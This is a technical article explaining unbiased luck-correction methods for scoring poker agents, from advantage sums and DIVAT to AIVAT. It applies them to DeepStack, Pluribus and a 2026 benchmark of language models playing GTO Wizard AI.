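An all-in hand is the simplest case. Suppose two players have each put 100 big blinds in the pot and have no decisions left, with cards still to come. One player, the favourite, has an 80% chance of winning. The favourite's raw result will be +100 or −100, with an average of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = +60 and an SD of 80. Let *Y* be the result of dealing the remaining cards, so that μ is +60, and set *c* to 1. The corrected score is then 100 − (100 − 60) = +60 if the favourite wins and −100 − (−100 − 60) = +60 if the favourite loses, so its variance is zero.

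This removes only the luck that comes after the all-in. A pair of aces has roughly an 80% chance of beating a pair of kings, and almost any two players would go all-in with those hands. In that case, the +60 mostly reflects who was dealt the aces.

### Correcting for every card

Before the last bet, nobody can calculate a hand's expected result exactly, because it depends on how the players will act. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, proved that a guess will do. The guess is a value function, *V*, which estimates what a player can expect to win from a given point in the hand. Each time cards come, the evaluator subtracts the value after those cards and adds back the average value over all the cards that could have come:

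corrected score = result + Σ (average *V* over all possible cards − *V* after the actual cards)

Zinkevich and colleagues call this the *advantage sum*. The term in brackets is negative after a lucky card and positive after an unlucky one.

A hand of limit hold'em from Billings and Kan shows how it works. Alfred had the ace and king of clubs, and Betty had the seven and six of hearts. The flop was a king, a five and a three, the turn was a ten, and the river was a four, which gave Betty a straight. Alfred lost 11 big blinds. A simple value function multiplies the pot by the player's chance of winning it if all betting stopped, then subtracts what the player has already put in. With this function, the luck in each deal is the change in Alfred's chance of winning times the size of the pot.

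| Cards dealt | Pot (big blinds) | Alfred's share before | Alfred's share after | Luck (big blinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cards | 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | +0.21 |
| Flop | 6 | 60.4% | 76.4% | +0.96 |
| Turn | 10 | 76.4% | 90.9% | +1.45 |
| River | 14 | 90.9% | 0% | −12.73 |

The first row counts the small blind as a full big blind. Alfred's luck adds up to −10.11, so his corrected score is −11 + 10.11 = −0.89 big blinds.

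That is still a loss, although Alfred played well. After the river card he bet, Betty raised and he called, and he lost 4 big blinds, as most players with his hand would have. The simple value function ignores future betting, so it attributes that loss to his play. Billings and Kan's more refined function includes the expected betting in the value of the river card, so it counts the loss as bad luck and scores the hand at +1.19 for Alfred.

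The two functions disagree about this hand, yet both give the right average over many hands. To see why, take any point at which a card is about to come, and let *p*(*e*) be the probability of card *e*. The correction after card *e* is the average value minus *V*(*e*). Averaged over all the cards that could come, it is

Σ *p*(*e*) *V*(*e*) − Σ *p*(*e*) *V*(*e*) = 0

The values cancel even if they are inaccurate. The players' strategies affect how often a hand reaches a given deal, but not which card comes next, so the correction at each deal averages zero. The corrections therefore add up to zero on average and leave the average score unchanged.

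Even an absurd value function passes this test. Suppose *V* is 1,000 big blinds when the river is a heart and 0 otherwise, and 11 of the 44 unseen cards are hearts. The average value is 250, so the correction is −750 after a heart and +250 after any other card. The corrections average zero, since 0.25 × 750 = 0.75 × 250, but they add noise with an SD of 433 big blinds. A bad value function therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that the variance is lowest when *V* is the true expected result, and close to the lowest when *V* is close to it.

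In practice, the proof requires the log to record every private card, including those in folded hands, because the value function uses them. The evaluator must also choose the value function before seeing the results, as *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) warns. If both conditions hold, a model cannot raise its expected score by tailoring its play to the value function.

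Some plausible corrections lack this protection. Billings and Kan had earlier used a tool that compared each decision with the best one a player could make if all the cards were face up. By that standard, Alfred's bet on the river was a mistake, although he had no way of knowing about the straight. The tool favoured cautious players because they reach the river with middling hands less often, and so are held to this impossible standard less often. An evaluator who judges a language model's calls by looking at the opponent's cards introduces the same bias.

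### Value functions built by hand and learned from data

Billings and Kan's refined function is part of DIVAT, the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool, which works only for two-player limit hold'em. The function assumes that from any point on, both players follow a fixed, honest policy of folding weak hands, betting strong ones in proportion to their strength, and never bluffing. Its value is the average result of playing that way over the cards still to come.

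One test of DIVAT used a match between a program that always called and one that always raised. Every hand reached a showdown with the same size of pot, so neither program could have an edge. After 100,000 hands, the raw winnings showed one of them ahead by 2.6 bb/100, while the DIVAT estimate of the difference was 0.09 bb/100.

Zinkevich and colleagues report a match between a human expert and a program in which DIVAT cut the standard deviation from 5.5 big blinds to 2.0. Raw winnings would have required about seven times as many hands for the same precision. After 500 hands, the raw result gave a *p*-value of 0.23 for the hypothesis that the expert had no edge, while DIVAT gave less than 0.0001.

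The correction does not always show which player was better. In another match, the professional Gautam Rao beat a program by 4.8 bb/100 over 7,030 hands, and DIVAT reduced that margin to 1.1. The standard deviations that Billings and Kan give imply standard errors of 6.9 bb/100 before correction and 2.5 after it. Neither result is enough to conclude that Rao was the better player, but the corrected one rules out a large advantage.

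Building DIVAT took extensive poker expertise. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) replaced the handmade policy with one learned from past hands. Its tool, MIVAT (the Informed Value Assessment Tool), makes *V* a weighted sum of features such as the player's chance of winning multiplied by the pot. The luck in a hand is then a weighted sum of the luck in each feature, and ordinary linear regression gives the weights that minimise the variance. This is the formula for *c*\* with several control variates instead of one.

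White and Bowling tested their functions on hands they had kept out of the training data. The last column below is the number of corrected hands needed to match the precision of 100 uncorrected ones.

| Game | Reduction in SD | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit | 62% | 15 |
| Two-player no-limit | 23% | 59 |
| Six-player limit | 18% | 67 |

The 62% comes from a version that used DIVAT's value as a feature and was trained on similar matches. A more general version without that feature reached 58%, close to DIVAT's 61% on the same hands, so learning from simple features worked nearly as well as the experts' design.

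White and Bowling suggest that better features, such as ones describing the betting, might help in two-player no-limit. Schmid got a similar result in a test on a million no-limit hands, using values from a program's own strategy rather than learned features. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation by 18%.

### Several players

In the *baseline* method of Davidson and colleagues, the evaluator puts a copy of any available poker program in every seat and has the copies play the same deals as the agents under test. The control variate is the result of the copy in the evaluated agent's seat. Its average is known to be zero, because the copies' results add up to zero on every deal and the agent is equally likely to get any seat. If the program usually loses 15 chips with a certain set of cards and the agent loses 20, most of the loss was probably bad luck. The method needs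 neither a value function nor repeated play by the agents under test.

Davidson and colleagues played each deal fifty times with the copies and used the average, because the program acts randomly. In three-player limit hold'em, this reduced the standard error by 22% to 50%, and by more than duplicate play did for each of the nine programs. In two-player no-limit, the reduction was between under 1% and 19%, and duplicate play reduced the error more in every pairing.

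Baseline can also score people individually. In one match, two professionals played 1,000 hands each on opposite sides of the same cards. Duplicate scoring showed that the pair had lost to the program, but not which player was responsible. Baseline showed that one had won 4 bb/100 and the other had lost 160.

The method would suit tables of language models, such as the ten-seat games at Vals AI. The models, which are expensive to run, would play each deal once, and an ordinary program could replay it at almost no cost.

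### Matches between two language models

When a language model plays a program such as GTO Wizard AI, the evaluator can get the program's action probabilities and use them to correct for luck in its choice of actions as well as in the cards. Provost and colleagues say that this lets them use a tenth as many hands. When two commercial models play each other, neither side's action probabilities are available, but all the methods in this section remain valid because they rely only on the probabilities of the cards.

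| Method | What the evaluator needs | Noise that remains | Cut in standard error, two-player no-limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate play | The same deals again, with memory cleared | Cards after the betting diverges; players' randomness | 2–33% |
| All-in correction | Both hands at the all-in | All luck before the all-in | Depends on how often players go all-in |
| Advantage sum, including MIVAT | A full log of the cards and a value function chosen in advance | Errors in the value function; players' randomness | 18–23% |
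| Baseline | Deals that can be replayed and a program for the game | Differences between the program's play and the models' | 1–19% |

These figures come from matches between poker programs, and language models may behave differently. If they carry over, the savings would be useful but moderate. At Game Arena's prices, an interval of ±4 bb/100 requires 240,000 hands and costs $85,000. A 23% cut in standard deviation would reduce this to 141,000 hands and $50,000, while the median gain from duplicate play would reduce it to about 197,000 hands and $70,000.

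An evaluator can combine duplicate play with a per-hand correction such as DIVAT by correcting each hand and then averaging the corrected scores of the pair. Both methods remove much of the same luck, so their gains do not simply multiply. In Billings and Kan's limit match, duplicate play alone cut the standard error by 51% for a given number of hands. Once DIVAT had corrected each hand, adding duplicate play cut it by only another 14%. The evaluator must also treat each pair as one observation when calculating the standard error, because its two scores are not independent.

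## Correcting for players' random choices with AIVAT

Correcting for the cards still leaves the luck of players' random choices in the score. A player who bluffs with a third of its jacks may happen to bluff when the opponent is about to fold, or when the opponent holds a king. An evaluator who knows the player's strategy knows the probability of each bluff as well as each card, and can correct for both in a similar way. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method, whose name stands for action-informed value assessment tool.

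AIVAT needs the strategy of only one player, called the *known player* below. Because two-player poker is zero-sum, the known player can be either the evaluated agent or the reference opponent.

### Averaging over the hands a player could have held

Suppose the known player acts first in Kuhn poker and follows an equilibrium strategy that always bets with the king, bets a third of the time with the jack, and never bets with the queen. In one hand it bets with the jack, the other player calls with the queen, and the known player loses 2 chips.

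The other player could not see the jack and would have called the same bet if it had been made with a king. When the other player has the queen, the known player is equally likely to have a jack or a king, but it bets three times as often with the king. So it has the king for three quarters of its bets against a queen, and the average result of a called bet is 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × (−2) = +1. The evaluator records +1 for this hand instead of −2.

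Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, in *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling*, introduced this technique, known as *imaginary observations*. Let *i* stand for a private hand that the known player could have held. Let *wᵢ* be the probability of the deal with hand *i*, multiplied by the probability that the known player would then have taken every action it took. AIVAT starts from the weighted average result, its base term:

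base = Σᵢ *wᵢ* × resultᵢ / Σᵢ *wᵢ*

The other player's action probabilities do not appear in *wᵢ*. That player cannot see *i*, so these probabilities would multiply every *wᵢ* by the same factor and cancel.

Imaginary observations remove the luck of which private hand the known player held, but not the luck of the public cards or of the known player's random choice to bet rather than check.

### Correcting an action

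The second part of AIVAT corrects for the known player's random actions the same way it corrects for cards. Suppose the player bets with probability 1/3 and checks with probability 2/3, and a value function values the bet at +0.4 chips and the check at −0.2. The average value before the action is 1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × (−0.2) = 0. If the player bets, the evaluator adds 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 to the score, because the more valuable action came up. If the player checks, the evaluator adds 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2. These corrections average 1/3 × (−0.4) + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.

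As with card corrections, the average would still be zero if the estimates were wrong.

AIVAT also averages these corrections over the hands the player could have held. Let *pᵢ*(*a*) be the probability of event *a* (a card or an action) when the known player holds hand *i*, and let *Vᵢ*(*a*) be the estimated value afterwards. If event *e* happens, then

correction = Σᵢ *wᵢ* Σₐ *pᵢ*(*a*) *Vᵢ*(*a*) / Σᵢ *wᵢ* − Σᵢ *wᵢ* *pᵢ*(*e*) *Vᵢ*(*e*) / Σᵢ *wᵢ* *pᵢ*(*e*)

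The first fraction is the average value before the event and the second is the average value after it. The weights differ because the event changes which cards are likely. Kings, for example, are more likely after a bet than before it. The calculation takes a single pass through the hand.

```
for each private hand i the known player could be dealt:
    w[i] = probability of being dealt i
correction = 0

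for each later card or action e, in order:
    if e is a card or an action of the known player:
        before = Σᵢ w[i] × Σₐ p(a | i) × V(i, a) / Σᵢ w[i]
        w[i]   = w[i] × p(e | i), for every i
        after  = Σᵢ w[i] × V(i, e) / Σᵢ w[i]
        correction = correction + before − after

base = Σᵢ w[i] × result(i) / Σᵢ w[i]
score = base + correction
```

The loop skips the other player's actions because their probabilities are unknown. At each step, the weights depend only on what has happened so far. Burch and colleagues give the example of a Leduc hand in which the public card is the jack of hearts. When AIVAT corrects for that card, it still includes the jack of hearts among the cards the known player might have held before it appeared. Simply adding imaginary observations to a card correction such as MIVAT would exclude that jack from the start.

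### A complete Kuhn hand

The hand with the bluffed jack shows all the steps. We assume the value function gives exact average results for equilibrium play, in which the other player calls a bet with a queen one time in three. Before the deal, the known player's average result is the game value, −1/18.

| Event | Average before | Average after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other player gets the queen | −1/18 | +1/3 | −7/18 |
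| Known player bets | +1/3 | +1 | −2/3 |
| Other player calls | | | none |

Against a queen, the known player averages −2/3 with a jack and +4/3 with a king, for a mean of +1/3. After it bets, it averages 0 with the jack and +4/3 with the king, which gives +1 when weighted one quarter and three quarters. AIVAT doesn't correct for the known player's own card, because averaging over the jack and king already accounts for it.

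The base term is +1, so the corrected score is 1 − 7/18 − 2/3 = −1/18. This is exactly the known player's long-run average, even though that player lost 2 chips in this hand. The table below compares AIVAT with simpler corrections that use the same exact values. The last column gives the standard deviation over all possible hands between these two players.

| Score | This hand (chips) | SD per hand (chips) |
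|---|---|---|
| Raw result | −2.00 | 1.35 |
| Corrected for the cards only | −1.39 | 0.61 |
| Corrected for the cards and the known player's actions | −2.06 | 0.38 |
| AIVAT, with imaginary observations | −0.06 | 0 |

It would take about 2,300 hands to show with 95% confidence that the first player is losing using raw results, but one hand is enough using AIVAT with exact values.

The third row is the shorter version of AIVAT that *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses. It needs the known player's probabilities only for the hand that player actually held. The remaining noise comes from the other player's choices. For example, when the known player bluffs against a queen, the known player loses 2 chips if the other player calls and wins 1 if the other player folds. In a Leduc match between a near-equilibrium program and a weaker one, this version cut the standard deviation from 3.96 chips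 to 1.39.

### When all the noise disappears

If the evaluator knows every player's probabilities and the value function is exact, even the shorter version removes all the variance. Let *V*₀ be the value before the deal, *V*₁ the value after the first event, and so on. The value before each event equals the value after the previous one, and the value after the last event is the result itself. The corrected score is

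result + (*V*₀ − *V*₁) + (*V*₁ − *V*₂) + … + (*V*ₖ₋₁ − result) = *V*₀

Everything cancels except *V*₀, the player's true average. Li and colleagues use this to test their software. With exact values and corrections at every point in Leduc, each of 200 hands scored within 10⁻¹⁵ chips of the true average, which is rounding error. Anyone who implements AIVAT can run the same check.

In the Kuhn hand, AIVAT reached zero variance without correcting for the other player's call. This worked because both players were at equilibrium, where a player holding the queen loses an average of 1 chip whether they call or fold, when the evaluator averages over the jacks and kings they might be facing.

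Mistakes by the other player do change the corrected score. Suppose that player folded a king to the bet, losing 1 chip when a call would have won 2. The corrected score for that hand would be 2.94, which is −1/18 plus the 3 chips the player lost by folding instead of calling. If the opponent makes such mistakes only occasionally, some noise remains even with an exact value function, because a short match may contain more or fewer of them than usual.

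At the other extreme, the evaluator may know only the probabilities of the cards. With no weights to calculate, the base term is the raw result. AIVAT then corrects only for the cards, which makes it the same as MIVAT.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

The proof is short. Take any point at which a card or an action of the known player comes next, and hold fixed the betting, the public cards and the other player's cards so far. The known player then has hand *i* with probability *wᵢ* / Σᵢ *wᵢ*, so the probability that the next event is *a* is

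*q*(*a*) = Σᵢ *wᵢ* *pᵢ*(*a*) / Σᵢ *wᵢ*

The second fraction in the correction is the value after the event. Its average over all possible events is

Σₐ *q*(*a*) × [Σᵢ *wᵢ* *pᵢ*(*a*) *Vᵢ*(*a*) / Σᵢ *wᵢ* *pᵢ*(*a*)] = Σₐ Σᵢ *wᵢ* *pᵢ*(*a*) *Vᵢ*(*a*) / Σᵢ *wᵢ*

This equals the first fraction, so the correction averages zero at every such point, whatever *V* is. The base term replaces each hand's result with the average result for a group of hands that differ only in the known player's private cards, weighted by how often each hand occurs. Replacing results with their group's average leaves the overall average unchanged. The corrected score therefore has the same average as the raw one.

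The argument depends on several assumptions.

- The probabilities must be the ones the known player really used. If a program reports that it bets a third of the time but in fact bets half the time, the corrections in the earlier example average 1/2 × (−0.4) + 1/2 × 0.2 = −0.1 chips, and no number of hands will remove that error.
- For imaginary observations, the evaluator needs those probabilities for every hand the player could have held. The other player must also have no way of telling those hands apart. If the known player takes longer to act with a jack and its opponent notices, the opponent's probabilities no longer cancel.
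- Both conditions for card corrections still apply: a full log of the private cards and a value function chosen in advance. Li and colleagues relax the second by proving that the value function may learn from earlier hands, as long as no hand influences its own correction.
- The evaluator must also decide where to apply corrections before seeing what happens there. Correcting only the checks in the example would add an average of 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.13 chips to the score.

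AIVAT does not require knowledge of the opponent's strategy. The opponent can be a person, or a program that changes its play from hand to hand, although the score then measures performance against whatever that opponent did during the match.

### The original experiments

Burch and colleagues first tested AIVAT in Leduc, with 100,000 hands per match, and then in HUNL, with a million. In each game, one match was between two copies of the same equilibrium or near-equilibrium program, and another between different players. The value function always came from self-play by an equilibrium or near-equilibrium strategy. The AIVAT results in the table use only one player's strategy.

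| Match | Card correction (MIVAT) | MIVAT with imaginary observations | AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, equilibrium against itself | 34% | 45% | 99.8% |
| Leduc, equilibrium against random calls and raises | 23% | 25% | 75% |
| HUNL, weak program against itself | 18% | 38% | 69% |
| HUNL, weak program against a stronger one | 18% | 39% | 68% |

*Reduction in the standard deviation of a hand's score.*

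The 99.8% surprised the researchers, who had expected to need both strategies to remove nearly all the noise. One was enough because equilibrium players are indifferent between the actions they randomize over, as in the Kuhn hand. Knowing both strategies raised the figure only to 99.9%.

In the second Leduc match, the opponent called or raised at random, so values from equilibrium play were a poor guide to what would happen next. AIVAT still removed three quarters of the standard deviation when given the equilibrium player's strategy. It removed 69% when given both strategies and 48% when given only the random player's. Presumably the value function's estimates for the random player's actions were so inaccurate that correcting for them added noise. An evaluator who can choose which corrections to apply may therefore not get the best result by applying them all.

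In that match, the equilibrium player's true win rate was 0.694 chips per hand. The three versions of AIVAT gave averages of 0.690, 0.687 and 0.696, all within about one standard error of the true rate.

The HUNL results are closer to what an evaluator faces in practice. The value function came from a simplified game with 8 million information sets, which could not distinguish most card situations. Even so, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by slightly more than a factor of three, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. An earlier version of *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) gives the big blind as 2 chips, so the standard deviation is about 13 big blinds without the correction and 4 with it. An interval of ±4 bb/100 would take about 405,000 hands without the correction and 39,000 with it.

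Most of that gain comes from the known player's strategy. Correcting for the cards alone would reduce the 405,000 hands only to about 272,000.

### DeepStack against 33 professionals

DeepStack was one of the first two programs to beat professionals at HUNL. For the match described in *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), the International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks in late 2016. Eleven finished, and the match totaled 44,852 hands.

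DeepStack suits AIVAT unusually well because, each time it acts, it calculates its action probabilities for every hand it could be holding and estimates what those hands are worth. The researchers used these estimates as the value function. Burch and colleagues report that the standard deviation fell by 85%, compared with 68% for the crude value function in their tests between programs. They say the 85% reduction cut the number of hands needed by a factor of 44, but the published intervals imply a factor of about 30.

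The table gives DeepStack's win rate in mbb/hand, with 95% confidence intervals, for four players who finished and for the whole match.

| Opponent | Raw | AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | −65 ± 648 | 126 ± 103 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |
| All 33 players | 492 ± 220 | 486 ± 40 |

AIVAT was hardly necessary for the match as a whole. DeepStack won by 49 bb/100, when a strong professional wins about 5, so even the raw margin was more than four standard errors above zero. If DeepStack had won by only 10 bb/100, the raw interval of ±22 bb/100 would have included zero, but the corrected interval of ±4 bb/100 would not.

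The correction mattered far more for individual players. The raw intervals show DeepStack ahead of only four of the eleven players who finished, and three had won chips from it. After correction, DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, and the margin was statistically significant for everyone except Sturc. Each of these players played only 3,000 hands, compared with 30,000 for each professional in the Libratus match.

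The researchers also used AIVAT to award the prizes, which went to the three finishers with the best corrected scores. This affected who got paid, because Lesnoy had the second-best result in chips but came eighth after correction. The corrected ranking is more likely to reflect skill, but players have to trust a calculation they cannot easily check.

Scores from very few hands need more caution, even after correction. Gaia Freire played only 76 hands and has an interval of ±136 mbb/hand, narrower than the ±143 for Phil Laak, who played 3,000. Those 76 hands probably included no very large pots, which would make the estimated standard deviation too low. Moravčík and colleagues claimed statistical significance only for players with at least 3,000 hands.

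Burch and colleagues also applied AIVAT to matches in which DeepStack and a human played until one of them had all the chips. Here they estimated the probability of winning a match. Their value function was each player's share of the chips, so a player with three quarters of the chips had an estimated 75% chance of winning. DeepStack won 14 of 28 matches, which gave a raw estimate of 50%, plus or minus 20, while AIVAT gave 59%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

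### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm (2019) tested Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, in two experiments of 10,000 hands each. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. In the second, two professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus.

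Pluribus lost 700 big blinds in the first experiment. Kim and Sandholm give this raw result as −70 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 88. With AIVAT, Pluribus's estimated win rate was +48 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25.

The two figures are consistent. They differ by 118 mbb/hand, or 1.3 standard errors of the raw score, so a player who wins 48 mbb/hand on average would quite often lose 70 mbb/hand or more over 10,000 hands. The raw loss was therefore not good evidence that Pluribus was the weaker player.

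The corrected result is also limited evidence on its own. Brown and Sandholm report a *p*-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning. A two-tailed test, which Moravčík and colleagues used for DeepStack, would give about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The second experiment adds independent support. Pluribus won 32 mbb/hand (standard error 15), for a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.014. Combining the two tests in the standard way gives about 0.002, so it is very unlikely that Pluribus had no edge in either format.

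The standard error was lower in the second experiment because the researchers knew the strategies of five of the six players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that they applied AIVAT separately to each copy of Pluribus. They also replayed each hand with another copy in the human's seat and subtracted its result, much as the baseline method does.

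AIVAT could not give useful scores for the individual professionals in the first experiment. Nobody knew their action probabilities, and most of their hands barely involved Pluribus, so there was little to correct apart from the cards. The researchers instead used a simpler correction that subtracted the expected value of each player's private cards. They paid the professionals between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand based on the result. None of the individual win rates was statistically significant.

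Kim and Sandholm later tried to correct the hands from the first experiment, but they didn't have Pluribus's action probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards. On the same 10,000 hands, their correction, which used a linear value function of the kind White and Bowling proposed, lowered the standard error from 88 to 85, while AIVAT lowered it to 25. The card correction reduced the number of hands needed for a given precision by about 7%, and AIVAT reduced it by about 92%. Part of the difference may come from the quality of the value functions.

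## Applying AIVAT to language models

When a commercial language model plays a poker program, only the program can supply the action probabilities that AIVAT needs, because the model samples its reasoning before it acts. The evaluator must therefore apply AIVAT with the program as the known player, then reverse the sign of the program's corrected score to get the model's.

### Guessing the model's probabilities

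An evaluator might be tempted to correct for the model's own choices as well, using estimated probabilities. In the earlier example, where a bet was worth 0.6 more than a check, assuming a betting probability of 1/3 instead of the true 1/2 biased the score by −0.1. With two actions, the general formula is

bias per visit = (assumed P(bet) − true P(bet)) × (value of bet − value of check)

If the values are in big blinds and a situation like the one in the example comes up once per hand, the model's score is off by 10 bb/100.

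The error from misjudging how often the model bets grows with the difference in value between its two actions, and is zero when they are worth the same. When betting is clearly better, a model that bets more often than the evaluator assumed is playing well, but the correction treats the resulting gain as luck and subtracts it.

An evaluator can't rely on the probabilities a model reports. In Foster's experiments, Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose the more likely option, even when he told it to mix. An evaluator also can't simply turn off the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. *PokerSkill* reports that the extended-reasoning modes of the models it tested require a temperature of 1.0.

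The evaluator could also sample the model several more times at each decision and use the average value of those answers in the correction. If the samples are independent, this adds no bias to the shorter version of AIVAT, but it is a poor use of money. Taking *m* extra samples at every decision multiplies the cost by about *m* + 1 and, at best, divides only the variance from the model's own choices by *m* + 1. For the same price, the evaluator could play *m* + 1 times as many hands, which divides all of the variance by *m* + 1.

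A limited correction is possible for models whose weights are public. Li and colleagues require the action probabilities to be correct given everything that came before the action, including the agent's internal state. An evaluator who can run the model can let it finish its reasoning, read off the probability of each action at that point, and correct for the final draw. This correction is valid but probably removes little noise. Suppose a third of the model's reasoning texts end in a firm decision to bet and the rest in a firm decision to check. The final probabilities are then always 0 or 1, so the correction is always zero, because all the randomness came from which reasoning text the model wrote.

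### Five thousand hands against GTO Wizard AI

In March 2026, Provost and colleagues published AIVAT scores for 15 language model configurations and four simple baseline agents. Their opponent, GTO Wizard AI, trained by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself and computes a new strategy at each decision. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the last winner of the annual competition for poker programs, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands.

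Each model played 5,000 hands, starting every hand with 200 big blinds. The prompt named the opponent, described it as a solver that approximates a Nash equilibrium, and told the model to maximise its expected value. The models had no calculator or other tools. The prompt explained the notation with a single sample hand, which mistakenly lists three checks on the river, where two players can make at most two.

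The scores and 95% intervals in the table below come from the detailed results in the paper's appendix. The "chips won" column shows the uncorrected result, and the last column shows the cost of all 5,000 hands.

| Agent | Corrected score (bb/100) | Chips won (bb/100) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 6.0 | −26.3 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 7.3 | +29.1 | $1,915 |
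| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 ± 7.6 | −22.2 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | +20.9 | $323 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 | −12.5 | $142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 ± 7.5 | −44.7 | $177 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 | −30.4 | $72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 ± 9.6 | −24.7 | $123 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.4 | −53.2 | $59 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 ± 13.5 | −54.9 | not listed |
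| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 | −85.7 | $612 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 ± 15.0 | −58.7 | $34 |
| *Always folds* | −64.6 ± 3.4 | −63.1 | |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 ± 17.8 | −159.1 | $15 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 | −173.1 | $403 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 ± 29.9 | −190.2 | $3 |
| *Always checks or calls* | −241.0 ± 26.2 | −269.3 | |
| *Acts at random* | −284.9 ± 29.6 | −301.7 | |
| *Always goes all-in* | −380.6 ± 4.3 | −332.4 | |

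Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, won chips from GTO Wizard AI, but both have clearly negative scores after AIVAT's correction. GTO Wizard states on its public benchmark page, the *AI Poker Leaderboard*, that no model has won, which is true only of the corrected scores. The appendix gives enough detail to follow GPT-5.4's score through each part of AIVAT.

| Step | GPT-5.4's result (bb/100) |
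|---|---|
| Chips won | +29.1 |
| Average over the hands GTO Wizard AI could have held | +5.5 |
| Subtract 9.6 for lucky cards | −4.1 |
| Subtract 13.8 for lucky actions by GTO Wizard AI | −17.8 |

The luck totals 47 bb/100, which is large but not unusual for a match of this length. If the raw standard deviation is 16 big blinds per hand, which is plausible with stacks this deep, the standard error over 5,000 hands is 23 bb/100. Among 15 configurations, one or two should be off by about 47 bb/100. Ranking by raw chips would have put GPT-5.4 first and Claude Opus 4.6 second, and both would have appeared to beat one of the strongest poker programs in the world.

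### What the published "±" means

Provost and colleagues' main results table reports uncertainty on two different scales. The caption defines the ± as "the standard deviation of the match", but the standard errors in the appendix show otherwise. The ± is one standard error in every GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 row, including Mini and Nano, and about 1.96 standard errors, the half-width of a 95% interval, in all the other rows. This makes GPT-5.3's result of −16 ± 3 look far more precise than Claude Opus 4.6's −20.4 ± 8.6. If both use 95% intervals, the margins are ±6.0 and ±8.6.

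This changes at least one comparison. GPT-5.4 Mini finished 28.3 bb/100 ahead of GPT-4. Someone who took both published figures as 95% intervals would calculate an interval of ±27 for the difference and conclude that Mini was better. The correct interval is ±31, which includes zero. (The main table also gives GPT-4o a score of −64.9 where the appendix has −60.9. The appendix figure agrees with the components listed beside it.)

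The standard error of the difference between two models' results is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). GPT-5.3 finished 4.3 bb/100 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, with a standard error of √(3.04² + 4.39²) = 5.3. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −6 to +15, so either model could be better. If the true gap is 4.3, telling the models apart would take about 29,000 hands each and cost around $8,000.

No two of the top five configurations can be told apart. GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting cost more than three times as much as at the next setting down, with no measurable gain. The three best configurations are clearly ahead of both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 is only just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 is not ahead of it. These comparisons treat each pair separately, and 15 configurations make 105 pairs, so a few borderline differences will appear by chance.

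GPT-4o, Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did not do measurably better than a baseline agent that always folds, and GPT-4 did much worse. The top five lost about as much as Slumbot did in 2022, though they may have faced a stronger version of the opponent. GPT-5.3 clearly improved on GPT-4, losing 16 bb/100 rather than 136.

Grok 4 came third in Game Arena's poker tournament, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and far ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, but here it lost about 38 bb/100 more than Claude and 30 more than Gemini. The two tests used different stacks and prompts, but one would expect this reversal from a player that is good at taking chips from weak opponents and makes big mistakes against a strong one.

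### Misread cards

Some of the losses have little to do with strategy. In about 2% of its hands, GPT-5.3 misstated the suits of its own cards in its explanation. It usually mistook two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, which are worth more because they are more likely to make a flush. For example, it called a raise with the queen of diamonds and nine of spades and described the hand as suited.

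Older models made worse mistakes. GPT-4 once announced five of a kind on a board with three fives and concluded that both players would probably split the pot. Claude Opus 4.5 reported a pair of kings on a board with only one king. *PokerSkill* cites a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four on a board of 5-4-3-4-3 but described its cards as a king and queen with "no pair". The paper says the model had three fours, but it actually had a full house.

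Provost and colleagues think that such errors explain some, but not all, of the gap to GTO Wizard AI. GPT-5.3's results support this view. It lost 0.16 big blinds per hand, so for the 2% of hands it misread to account for the whole loss, it would have had to lose an average of 8 big blinds on each of them. Confusing suited cards with unsuited ones rarely loses that much.

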